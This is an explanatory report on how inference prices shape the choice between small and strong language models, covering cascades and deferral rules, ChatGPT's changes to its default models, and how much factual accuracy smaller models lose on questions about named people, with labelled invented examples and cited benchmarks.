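# Cheaper models on high-stakes questions: how inference costs drive model choice, and whether deferral keeps answers reliable

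## The choice between a small model, a strong model and a system that uses both

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Businesses build these models into search tools, help desks and personal assistants, and pay for every answer. The companies that sell models usually offer several. A strong model makes fewer mistakes than a small one, but it is slower and costs many times as much. A business that answers a million questions a day has to choose between them, and the difference in cost gives it a reason to choose the small one.

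A small model may be a sensible choice for a question about the wording of an email, but it is harder to defend where a wrong answer does harm. If an assistant falsely tells users that a surgeon lost her licence, she may lose patients without ever learning why. Engineers usually compromise by building a system that uses the small model for most questions and either passes the risky ones to a stronger model or a person, or leaves them unanswered. Saving money this way is easy, but keeping the answers reliable is much harder because it depends on which questions the system passes on.

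### What an answer costs

Inference cost is the money, computing time or delay involved in running a trained model on a query. Sellers bill by the token, a short run of text that is often a word or part of one. To calculate a charge, OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adds the results. Input tokens are the user's question and any instructions and documents the business sends with it. Output tokens are what the model writes back, and they cost five times as much as input tokens on the current main models of both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

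In November 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost 20 times as much, and Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40, cost 80 times as much. OpenAI charged the same as Haiku 5.5 for its cheapest current model, GPT-6 Luna, and the same as Fable 5.2 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A query with 600 input tokens and 400 output tokens would therefore cost about $0.00026 on Haiku 5.5 and $0.021 on Fable 5.2. Anthropic charges half its usual rates to customers who can wait for batch processing, and double the usual rates on Fable 5.2 to customers who want output up to two and a half times as fast.

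Part of the gap between small and strong models comes from the hardware. A model consists of parameters, numbers that training has fixed, and Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, set out how they turn into cost. In the simplest case one chip serves a model that uses all its parameters for every token. The chip performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and it also has to read the parameters from memory. The slower of the two jobs sets the time:

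chip time per token = the larger of (p × N) / (b × B) and (2 × N) / C

N is the number of parameters, p the memory each parameter takes up, b the number of requests the chip serves together, B the speed at which it reads memory and C the speed at which it does arithmetic. Serving more requests together reduces the reading time per request but not the arithmetic time. Both terms are proportional to N, so a model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the chip time.

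Market prices are less closely tied to size. Erdil cites 2024 figures for two versions of the open model Llama 3. The version with 8 billion parameters cost about 20 cents per million tokens, and the one with 70 billion cost about 90 cents, or four and a half times as much for nearly nine times the parameters. The smaller version was also faster, at roughly 400 tokens a second compared with 150.

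The number of tokens matters as much as the price of each. Many current models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, this can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which OpenAI bills as output. In the guide's sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. At $40 per million output tokens, 10,000 reasoning tokens add 40 cents to an answer whose visible part costs less than 2 cents. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared models on seven benchmarks and found that hidden reasoning often accounts for most inference spending.

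A model's list price is a poor guide to what a finished answer costs. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) makes this point in general terms, and *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of routing for software agents, supports it with measurements. GPT-5-nano, one of the two cheapest models in that study, used reasoning tokens on 86% of queries, while GPT-5.3-chat used them on 12%. Qwen-3.5-9B had a lower list price than GPT-5-nano but cost 29% more per query, because it split the same text into about twice as many input tokens and wrote more.

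On questions of fact, a business probably can't replace the strong model by letting the small one reason for longer. Wani and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped in competition mathematics and programming, where each step builds on the last, but helped little on tests of knowledge, because reasoning can't reliably recover a fact that the model lacks. They used exam questions, not questions about people, but answering whether a surgeon lost her licence also depends on whether the model has learned that fact.

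### One query, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether Maria Keller, an invented surgeon, ever lost her medical licence. This is a named-person query, because any answer will assert a fact about an identifiable person.

A router is a component that reads the query and picks one model to answer it before any model has written anything. It might send every query that contains a personal name to the strong model, or it might use a classifier trained to predict how hard a question is. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines routing by this single early decision. The business pays for only one answer, but the router must choose a model for the question about Keller without seeing what the small model would write about her.

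A cascade lets the small model answer first. For example, it might write that Keller lost her licence in 2019. The system then gives the answer a confidence score, a number meant to track how likely the answer is to be right. A deferral rule compares the score with a threshold, say 0.80 (choosing a good threshold is itself a problem). If the score is 0.62, the system defers, which means it passes the query on instead of delivering the small model's answer. With a score of 0.91 it would have delivered the answer, and if Keller never lost her licence, that would have been an accepted error, a wrong answer from the small model that the system delivers.

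A system that defers a query can escalate it to a stronger model, which answers the question afresh. It can also pass the query to a person or abstain, which means that it gives no answer or says that it does not know. Escalation makes the user wait for two models in turn and the business pay for both. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) describes a design that avoids some of this double payment. A router sends hard queries straight to the strong model, and a second stage checks the answers to the rest and escalates the queries whose answers it rejects.

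### The cost and the error rate of a cascade

Write c₁ for the small model's average cost per query, c₂ for the strong model's, and r for the escalation rate, the share of queries that the system escalates. Every query incurs the small model's cost, and the escalated ones incur the strong model's cost on top:

average cost per query = c₁ + r × c₂

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) gives an example in which the strong model costs 2.7 times as much as the small one and the system accepts 80% of the small model's answers. The average cost per question is 1 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 1.54 times that of the small model, 43% less than sending every question to the strong model. A cascade is cheaper than the strong model alone only if the share of accepted answers exceeds c₁/c₂, the small model's cost divided by the strong model's, which is 37% here. Below that, the business spends more on small-model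 answers it throws away than it saves on the ones it keeps.

The formula is easy to misapply, because c₂ must be the strong model's cost on the queries that reach it, and hard queries are often long. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) consider a router that sends 2% of queries to a model with a price 25 times higher. Compared with using the strong model for every query, the router saves about 94% if all queries use the same number of tokens, but less than a third if the 2% each use 100 times as many tokens as the others.

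Wrong answers reach users by two paths. The small model errs and the system accepts its answer, or the system escalates the query and the strong model errs:

delivered error rate = (1 − r) × e₁ + r × e₂

Here e₁ is the small model's error rate on the answers the system accepts, and e₂ is the strong model's error rate on the queries the system escalates. Benchmarks instead report each model's overall error rate. A useful deferral rule makes e₁ lower than the small model's overall rate because it holds back many of the wrong answers. It tends to make e₂ higher than the strong model's overall rate because the escalated queries are harder.

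Elbakoury and colleagues show with an example that benchmark figures can overstate a cascade's accuracy. Half of the queries are easy and half are hard. The small model gets every easy query right, and the system escalates exactly the hard ones. The strong model also gets every easy query right but only a fifth of the hard ones, so it scores 60% overall. Using that 60% in the formula gives an expected accuracy of 80% for the cascade. Its actual accuracy is 60%, because the strong model receives only hard queries.

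Escalation improves the result only when the small model is wrong and the strong model is right. If both are wrong, it wastes money, and if only the small model is right, it replaces a good answer with a bad one. Cascades still do well in tests. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compares cascades built from a pool of eight models with the best single model that the same budget could buy. Two-model cascades raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the confidence score. The gains were 6.2 to 8.2 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that is probably the closest of the five benchmarks to questions about people. These are averages over whole benchmarks, though, and high-stakes questions may be a small part of what a business receives.

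### A rare class of queries inside a good average

The business and all its figures in this example are invented. Its assistant receives 1,000,000 queries a day, of which 20,000 are named-person queries. The small model costs $0.001 per query and the strong model $0.02. On ordinary queries, the small model is wrong 10% of the time and the strong model 4%. On named-person queries, the small model is wrong 30% of the time and the strong model 10%. The prices are plausible. The strong model's is close to the $0.021 calculated above for Fable 5.2, and a model at Haiku 5.5's rates would cost $0.001 on the same query if it added about 1,500 reasoning tokens.

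| System (invented example) | Cost per day | Wrong answers per day, ordinary queries | Wrong answers per day, named-person queries | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | $1,000 | 98,000 | 6,000 | 10.4% |
| Strong model only | $20,000 | 39,200 | 2,000 | 4.1% |
| Cascade that escalates 20% | $5,000 | depends on which queries it escalates | depends on which queries it escalates | depends on which queries it escalates |

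The cascade's $5,000 consists of $1,000 for a million small-model answers and $4,000 for 200,000 strong-model answers. The cascade is cheaper than the strong model alone as long as it escalates less than 95% of the traffic. A router that sent the same 20% to the strong model would cost $4,800, plus the cost of running the router.

The overall error rate says little about the 20,000 queries that matter most. If the small model got every one of them wrong, its overall error rate would rise only from 10.4% to 11.8%. Elbakoury and colleagues give a more extreme hypothetical case, in which a strong model is always right, a cheap one is right on 99% of the traffic, and all the cheap model's failures fall on one type of question about how medicines interact. The cheap model exactly meets a target of "99% of the strong model's quality", but everyone who asks that type of question gets a wrong answer.

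Setting targets as a percentage of the strong model's score also makes losses sound small. In the invented example, the small model answers 89.6% of all queries correctly and the strong model 95.9%. A manager could truthfully report that the small model keeps 93% of the strong model's accuracy, even though wrong answers about people triple from 2,000 to 6,000 a day. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend a separate minimum for each class of query that needs protection. The business must then define those classes and measure performance on each, and a class that is too broad can hide a failure in the same way.

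The table omits the cascade's figure for named-person errors because the escalation rate does not determine it. If the system chose its 20% at random, it would escalate 4,000 of the named-person queries and still give 5,200 wrong answers about people each day. If the small model's answers about people all scored above the threshold, the system would escalate none of them and give 6,000 wrong answers. If it escalated all 20,000, it would give 2,000 wrong answers, the same as the strong model alone. Each of these cascades costs $5,000 a day, and if they choose at random among the ordinary queries, their overall error rates all lie between 8.9% and 9.2%.

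## Finding out whether cost is choosing the model

A business may choose a small model for its price, or because it answers faster and is good enough for most questions. People who worry about cheap models tend to treat three claims as one: that cost leads businesses to send more questions to small models, that these include high-stakes questions, and that this causes harm. There is good evidence for the first claim. The evidence on the second is mostly indirect, and evidence for the third is hard to find.

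ChatGPT is the most useful public case because about a billion people use it each week and OpenAI publishes notes when it changes which model a group of users gets.

### ChatGPT's router, August to December 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it the default for everyone with an account. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as "a single auto-switching system". A router sent each query to a fast, cheap model or a slower reasoning model. Paid subscribers could still choose a model by hand.

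At first the router sent more work to the expensive models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shortly after the launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports these figures and adds that many users don't know that ChatGPT contains several models. Hardly any free users had been choosing a reasoning model themselves, so the router gave them more computing than they would have asked for. Altman's figures don't show which questions the router sent to reasoning models.

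On 11 December 2025, after four months, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a $5 plan available in some regions. Their queries now went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note, in which OpenAI said it wanted "to maximize choice". Free users could still select a reasoning model from a menu, but the figures from before the router suggest that few would.

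OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder also reports, citing a single unnamed source, that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Both The Decoder and Gizmodo stress cost as the explanation, but this is their own inference. Neither cites a document or an OpenAI employee as evidence that cost drove the decision.

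OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, who wait just as long for a reasoning model but whose fees help pay for it. That fits the cost explanation fairly well, though paying users may also ask harder questions and be more patient. In September 2026 OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro as well, except for safety purposes, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. That makes it less likely that the December change was only a way to save money on free users. Cost probably played a part, but outsiders can't tell how much it mattered.

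### What a free user gets now

In December 2025, a free user with a serious question could still select a strong model. OpenAI has since removed that option. In March 2026, it began using GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, for the "Thinking" option offered to free and Go users. In August, it gave them a new default, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in a family whose flagship is Sol. Free users also got unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions, but the button only makes Luna reason for longer. Wani and colleagues found that extra reasoning helps little when the model lacks the relevant fact.

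The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described this as restricting free users to OpenAI's weakest model. OpenAI objected that Luna was better than the previous free default, GPT-5.5 Instant, and that free users had only gained. The Decoder accepted that but maintained its main point, that free users had lost all access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. OpenAI was comparing Luna with what free users had before, while The Decoder was comparing it with what paying users had on the same day.

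The free default has changed again since then. OpenAI began moving free and Go users to GPT-6 Luna on 8 October 2026, a day after it began moving paying users to GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the free default, although it is recent enough to cover GPT-6.2. The release note that gives the 8 October date is probably more reliable. Either way, free users get a Luna model, the cheapest line OpenAI sells.

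A company can also make an answer cheaper without changing the model. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the thinking time of two settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally lowered the thinking time of a third setting, Extended, which was meant for questions that needed more thought. OpenAI restored it on 4 February, so for 25 days people who chose Extended got less reasoning than it had previously provided, though the label hadn't changed.

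### Google Search and business customers

When Google brought Gemini 3, then its strongest model, to Search in November 2025, it announced that automatic model selection would send the hardest questions from AI Pro and Ultra subscribers to Gemini 3, while faster models would keep answering simpler ones. Two people who typed the same difficult question could therefore get answers from different models because only one of them paid. Difficulty is also a poor measure of stakes. The question "Did Maria Keller lose her medical licence?" has high stakes, but it is short and plain, so a router that looks for hard questions may well class it as easy.

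Replit, which sells tools for making software with AI, has been unusually direct about cost compared with other businesses that build on other companies' models. In August 2026 it introduced a mode that runs on GPT-5.6 Luna and made it the default for subscribers who pay $20 or $100 a month. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price on 30 July had made this possible, and that many tasks don't need the most capable models. Subscribers can do simple work in this mode and save their limited budget for larger models. This is good evidence that a price can change a default, but Replit's customers are mostly building software, so we can't infer much from it about medical questions or questions about people.

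When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 mini in March 2026, it noted that Enterprise customers could still make that small model the default for automatic routing. Administrators of Business and Enterprise accounts can also control which models their colleagues use. An employee who asks ChatGPT about employment law might therefore get a small model because of a setting an administrator chose months earlier. The existence of the option suggests that some customers wanted it, but doesn't show how many use it.

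Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports Altman's remark that every enterprise is now thinking about what it spends on AI and what it gets in return. He made the remark while promoting GPT-5.6 Sol as 54% more token-efficient on programming tasks. Both the remark and the figure come from a seller, as do OpenAI's other claims about value for money. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Terra, the company's mid-range model, performed competitively with GPT-5.5 at half the cost. OpenAI later advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as offering "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the token prices of Astra, its most capable model. Buyers can easily check the prices, but whether the quality claims hold depends on their tasks.

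Falling prices can weaken the motive for using a small model, but only if the strong model's price falls. In the invented example, the small model costs $1,000 a day for all the traffic and the strong model $20,000, so the small one saves $19,000. If the small model's price fell by 80%, as Luna's did, the saving would grow only to $19,800. If the strong model's price fell by 80%, the saving would shrink to $3,000. A manager who looks only at ratios would overestimate the effect of the small model's price cut, which widens the gap from 20-fold to 100-fold but adds only $800 a day to the saving.

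### The case that a cheap default is good enough

The best argument against worrying about cheap defaults is that they keep improving. In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default for all ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that in internal tests on high-stakes prompts, in areas such as medicine, law and finance, the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims (false statements that a model makes up) than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims.

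OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another internal test, on financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Luna reduced the share of answers that contained any factual mistake by about 62%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reduced it by about 68%.

Those two percentages imply that for every 100 flawed answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model, Luna, would give about 38 on the same prompts, and the paid one, Sol, about 32. Luna therefore produced roughly 19% more flawed answers than Sol. That difference is real but far smaller than in the invented example, where the small model is wrong about people three times as often as the strong one. On questions like those in OpenAI's test, a business would gain less by paying for Sol than the invented figures suggest.

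Web search may explain part of the narrow gap. OpenAI says that Sol makes fewer mistakes partly because it better uses the sources it finds. If Luna could also search during the test, it could have looked up facts that were missing from its training. A business that runs a small model without search cannot count on the same result.

OpenAI's figures are hard to interpret. The 52.5% is a reduction in false claims, while the 62% and 68% are reductions in answers with at least one error, so they can't be combined to give the total improvement since GPT-5.3 Instant. The number of false claims also depends on how much a model writes. If one model makes 20 claims in an answer, two of them false, and its successor makes 10, one of them false, the successor makes half as many false claims, but each of its claims is just as likely to be wrong. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as tighter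 than its predecessor's but doesn't say whether the 52.5% is adjusted for length. It also doesn't publish the underlying error rates, so a reader can't tell whether the share of answers with errors fell from 40% to 15% or from 4% to 1.5%.

A newer default model can also be worse in some respects. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese business news article, describes the safety report OpenAI published with the October release. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Luna does better than GPT-5.6 Luna on nearly all measures of factual accuracy, including on medical, legal and financial questions. But the score fell from 0.927 to 0.734 on a test of whether the model avoids encouraging emotional dependence in users under 18. Luna's average answer on a medical benchmark also grew from 2,920 characters to 5,289. At the same price per token, 81% more text makes each answer more expensive and gives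 the model more chances to state something false.

None of these comparisons shows whether free users lost accuracy in December 2025, because they compare new default models with older ones. A test of the rollback would compare GPT-5.2 Instant with the reasoning model on the questions that the router had been sending to the reasoning model.

### High-stakes questions and harm

Small models certainly answer some high-stakes questions, because a default model handles whatever people ask. OpenAI would have little reason to test Luna on medical and legal prompts if its users never sent any. In July 2026, OpenAI also began letting adults in the United States, including free users, connect their medical records to ChatGPT and ask about test results and medications. In October, it extended a similar service for bank accounts and investments to free and Go users. The announcements don't name the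 model that answers these questions, so it may not be the one that handles ordinary chats.

It is much less clear that cost moved those questions from a strong model to a small one. The 2025 router may have sent mostly mathematics and programming questions to the strong model and left questions about surgeons with the fast one all along. In that case, removing the router made no difference to the people ChatGPT was asked about, but it made a large difference if the router had been sending medical and legal questions to the strong model. The rise from under 1% to 7% is compatible with either possibility, and only a breakdown by subject could show which is true.

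Showing harm requires evidence that the small model was wrong where the strong one would have been right, and that someone believed the answer and acted on it. A count of questions isn't enough. The Decoder mentions a case in which an earlier Instant model got a data analysis completely wrong and its larger reasoning counterpart did not. This single example shows that the choice of model can matter, but not how often it does. Speed also has value, because a person who gives up after waiting two minutes gets no benefit from the better answer and may find a worse one elsewhere.

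Prices and subscriptions affect which model answers, as Replit and Google have said of their own products. High-stakes questions are very likely among those affected, because defaults and usage limits rarely depend on a question's subject. It is plausible that people have suffered as a result, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they have.

### What to check inside a system

Someone who runs such a system, or audits it from inside, has records that outsiders lack. The most useful is a log with one line per query, giving the type of question, the exact version of the model that answered, the number of reasoning tokens, the cost, and the reason that model was used. The reason matters because the same small model can be used for different reasons. In early 2026, as The Decoder noted, ChatGPT used its Instant model when the router judged that a question needed no reasoning, and also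 when a user had run out of credits for heavier models, regardless of the question.

With such a log, an auditor can compare the weeks before and after a price change or a budget cut. If the small model's share of named-person queries rises while the questions stay much the same, cost is the likely cause. A jump towards the end of each billing period would also suggest this. The auditor has to compare each type of question separately, because the overall escalation rate can hide a large change in one type. In the invented example, named-person queries are 2% of the traffic, so if all of them moved from the strong model to the small one, the escalation rate would fall only from 20% to 18%, which most managers would take for ordinary variation.

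Usage limits need a separate check, because they can override a careful deferral rule. Suppose the invented business escalates all 20,000 named-person queries each day, along with 180,000 ordinary ones chosen at random, but its finance department caps spending on the strong model at $3,000 a day. That pays for 150,000 escalations, so the money runs out after three quarters of the day's traffic, and users get the small model's answers for the rest of the day.

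| Invented example, per day | No cap | Cap of $3,000 on the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Named-person queries that the strong model answers | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Wrong answers about people | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Overall error rate | 8.9% | 9.3% |

The cap saves $1,000 a day and barely changes the overall error rate, but it increases wrong answers about people by half. The deferral rule hasn't changed, so an auditor who read only the rule would conclude that the strong model answers every question about a person.

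Commercial products differ in what they do when users reach a usage limit. OpenAI says ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers on the $200 Pro plan to a GPT-5.6 model at a medium thinking level when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. In July 2026 the company introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini solely as a fallback for people who had reached their limits, and left it out of the model menu. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, was more open about switching and in late 2025 began offering users a smaller model once they had used 90% of their allowance. For high-stakes questions, a business could also refuse to switch models and tell the user to try again later. An auditor should run a test account up to its limit, send it a few named-person queries, and check which model answers and whether the user is told about the switch.

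The last thing to establish is who can change the default model and whether anyone has to approve the change. The seller can change it. OpenAI explained that when it released GPT-5.5 Instant, it also supplied the model to developers under the name "chat-latest". Software that requests a model by a name like that can start getting a different one without any change to its code, so tests run on the old model may no longer apply. A business can often avoid this by naming a fixed version and testing the replacement before it switches.

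Inside the business, an administrator may be able to switch a whole department to a small model with one setting, and an engineer may be able to adjust a threshold. For each change, an auditor should look for the date, the name of the person who made it, the stated reason, and test results for high-stakes types of question. If the file contains a savings forecast but no such results, the business chose the model because of cost.

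Users usually have the least control, and they may think they have more than they do. OpenAI warns in its help pages that on the Plus and Pro plans, typing "think harder" into ChatGPT does not raise the thinking level. Users have to change the setting by hand.

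## Measuring what a smaller model loses on questions about named people

A business that uses a smaller model to save money loses a modest amount of accuracy on many tasks, and that loss shrinks as small models improve. The loss is larger and more persistent for facts about particular people, because extra reasoning can't replace a fact the model never learned.

### Why rare facts take a large model

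A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, and researchers measure the amount in bits. One bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question. Recording a year from a range of about 500 takes roughly nine bits, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 512 possibilities. Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that they could store about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

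Models reach two bits per parameter only with facts they have seen many times, so they may not have room for facts about everyone with a public record. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models stored two bits per parameter when each fact came up 1,000 times in training, and one bit when it came up 100 times. A surgeon's name, by comparison, may appear on a dozen web pages. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that capacity grew in proportion to size in models of up to half a billion parameters, and concluded that models of common sizes would have difficulty memorising all public facts.

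Most people are rare in this sense. *LMEnt* (2025) groups the people, places and things on Wikipedia by how many links point to them, and 99.7% fall outside the most-linked group. *Beyond Questions* (2026) took a random sample of entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found that 62% had fewer than 20 statements and about 5% had 50 or more. Most surgeons appear in neither Wikipedia nor Wikidata.

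*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measures how factual knowledge varies with model size. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, removed 89 that were ambiguous or wrong, and tested 201 models on the rest. Among the 93 open models used to measure the effect of size, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. At a fixed size, newer models gained only about 0.1 points a month, which could be chance, compared with about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A new small model may therefore reason as well as an older large one and still know fewer facts. If a cheap default model gets better at questions about people, it is probably because it has more parameters, uses search better or declines more often.

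Li's choice of questions somewhat favours large models. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a stronger reference model got them wrong and a weaker one got them right. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also removes some evidence against the importance of size. SimpleQA, which Li didn't write or filter, gives much the same result, though only for ten models. Size explains about 90% of the variation in those models' scores, and release date explains almost none.

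The effect of model size depends on how obscure the fact is. A tenfold increase in parameters added 7 points on Li's easiest questions, 28 to 30 on the two middle levels, and only 2 on the hardest. Small models already get the famous facts right, and even the largest models miss most of the very obscure ones. A business that switches to a small model will probably lose the most accuracy on questions about people of middling prominence, such as a surgeon who is well known within her field.

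Price is only a rough guide to how much factual knowledge a model has stored. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The amount of computation per token depends on the parameters in use, but Li found that total parameters predicted factual accuracy better. Such a model can therefore store more facts than its computation per token suggests. Sellers of closed models rarely disclose either parameter count, so a buyer has to test the models.

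### How a model fills the gap

Li's questions include 345 about computer scientists. Each asks for the person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author, and tells the model to say so if it doesn't recognise the person. On average, 7% of the models recognised a researcher with fewer than 100 citations, and 59% recognised one with 10,000 or more. At similar citation counts, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names. The true difference may be smaller, because the database inflated some researchers' citation counts by including those of namesakes. If the difference is real, people with common names bear more of the risk when a business picks a cheap model.

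A model that recognises a name may also be unable to give a particular fact about the person. On Li's questions about prominent institutions and places, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Similarly, a model's training data may include a great deal about a well-known surgeon but nothing about her licence.

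Recognising a name seems to affect whether a model answers at all. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into distinct features, and found features that indicate whether the model recognises a name. Adjusting these features could make a chat model refuse questions about subjects it knew, or invent details about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. If the features respond mainly to the name, a model could recognise a famous person and, when asked for a fact it lacks, make one up instead of refusing.

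A model that doesn't refuse writes what usually comes next in texts of that kind. A surgeon's biography normally includes a medical school, a hospital and some dates, so a model can supply all of them in the right form without having learned any. *RPDR* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that models tend to mix up rare facts with more popular ones. Maria Keller, the invented surgeon, might end up with the career of a better-known Keller. *HalluSAE* (2026) linked some internal features to errors that swap names and others to errors that swap numbers. Dates are especially risky because almost any year looks plausible. In Li's tests, models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years but to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals.

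A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and when a small model is confidently wrong, the correct token often ranks far down the list. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured that rank for confident errors by two small models. The correct token typically ranked fifth or sixth on well-known subjects, but on obscure ones its median rank was 16 in Qwen-8B and 42 in Mistral-7B, so asking the same model again is unlikely to produce it. The paper attributes part of the problem to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because it pushes models to answer even when they have no basis for an answer.

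A leading question makes this worse. If a user asks "What is Maria Keller known for?", the model can easily say that it doesn't know her. The question "In what year did Maria Keller lose her medical licence?" assumes the accusation is true and asks only for a year, the kind of detail that models often get wrong. If Keller never lost her licence, the model has to reject the premise, and its training data will be little help because people rarely write that a surgeon has kept her licence.

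### Accuracy and wrong answers by size

OpenAI's PersonQA consists of questions about people, with answers drawn from public facts. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions on many subjects. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results on both for two open models from one family, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Neither model could search the web. The figures date from August 2025 and are outdated as a guide to current models, but they still show why a buyer needs two numbers.

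| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |
| PersonQA, gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |
| SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |

The last column is the remainder, presumably questions the model declined to answer. On PersonQA the larger model was right almost twice as often, but the smaller model's rate of wrong answers was only 4 points higher because it left more questions unanswered. Of the questions each model answered, the smaller one got 77% wrong and the larger one 62%. On SimpleQA the smaller model almost never declined, and the gap in wrong answers grew to 13 points.

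Older PersonQA results show that a newer model can also be worse. In April 2025, Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reported that OpenAI's o1 answered 16% of the questions incorrectly, its successor o3 33%, and the smaller o4-mini 48%. The August model card gives o4-mini's error rate as 36%, so scores from different reports can't be compared safely.

OpenAI's main 2026 reports test for factual errors using conversations that users had flagged for such errors. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) finds that larger models tend to do better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the models reason very little. Neither report's hallucination section includes PersonQA results, so these sections don't show how often either model is wrong about people.

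OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August report on the models behind ChatGPT, compares the small model, Luna, with Sol on three sets of prompts. Luna came close to Sol on high-stakes prompts but fell further behind on conversations that depend heavily on facts and on conversations that users had flagged. On those two sets, Luna reduced errors by roughly 30% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol by roughly 60%. For every 100 errors by the older model, Luna would make about 70 and Sol about 40, so Luna makes about 75% more errors than Sol. Questions about people could resemble any of the three sets, and OpenAI doesn't report them separately.

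Anthropic (2026) tests its models on questions from 41 subjects without letting them look anything up, and grades each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper complement to Opus 5.5, got more questions right than Sonnet 5 but also gave slightly more wrong answers. When Anthropic weighed right answers against wrong ones, Sonnet 5.5 scored above Sonnet 5 and below the other Claude models tested. Anthropic's summary for Haiku 5.5, the small model a cost-conscious business would look at first, gives no result for made-up facts.

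A model's readiness to decline can matter more than its size. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models on 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. It therefore gave wrong answers to at most 1% of the questions, though it would be nearly useless as an assistant. Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy, 65%, and an overall score of 43. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the published description, Fable 5 gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions.

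Li measured the same rate on the three most obscure levels and found that it varied more with a model's company and generation than with its size. Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer to 89–97% of the questions they didn't answer correctly. The rate was 3–4% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and nano, and 98–99% for the older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Suppose two small models each know the answers to 40 of 100 questions. A model with a rate of 95% would give 57 wrong answers, while one with a rate of 4% would give two or three.

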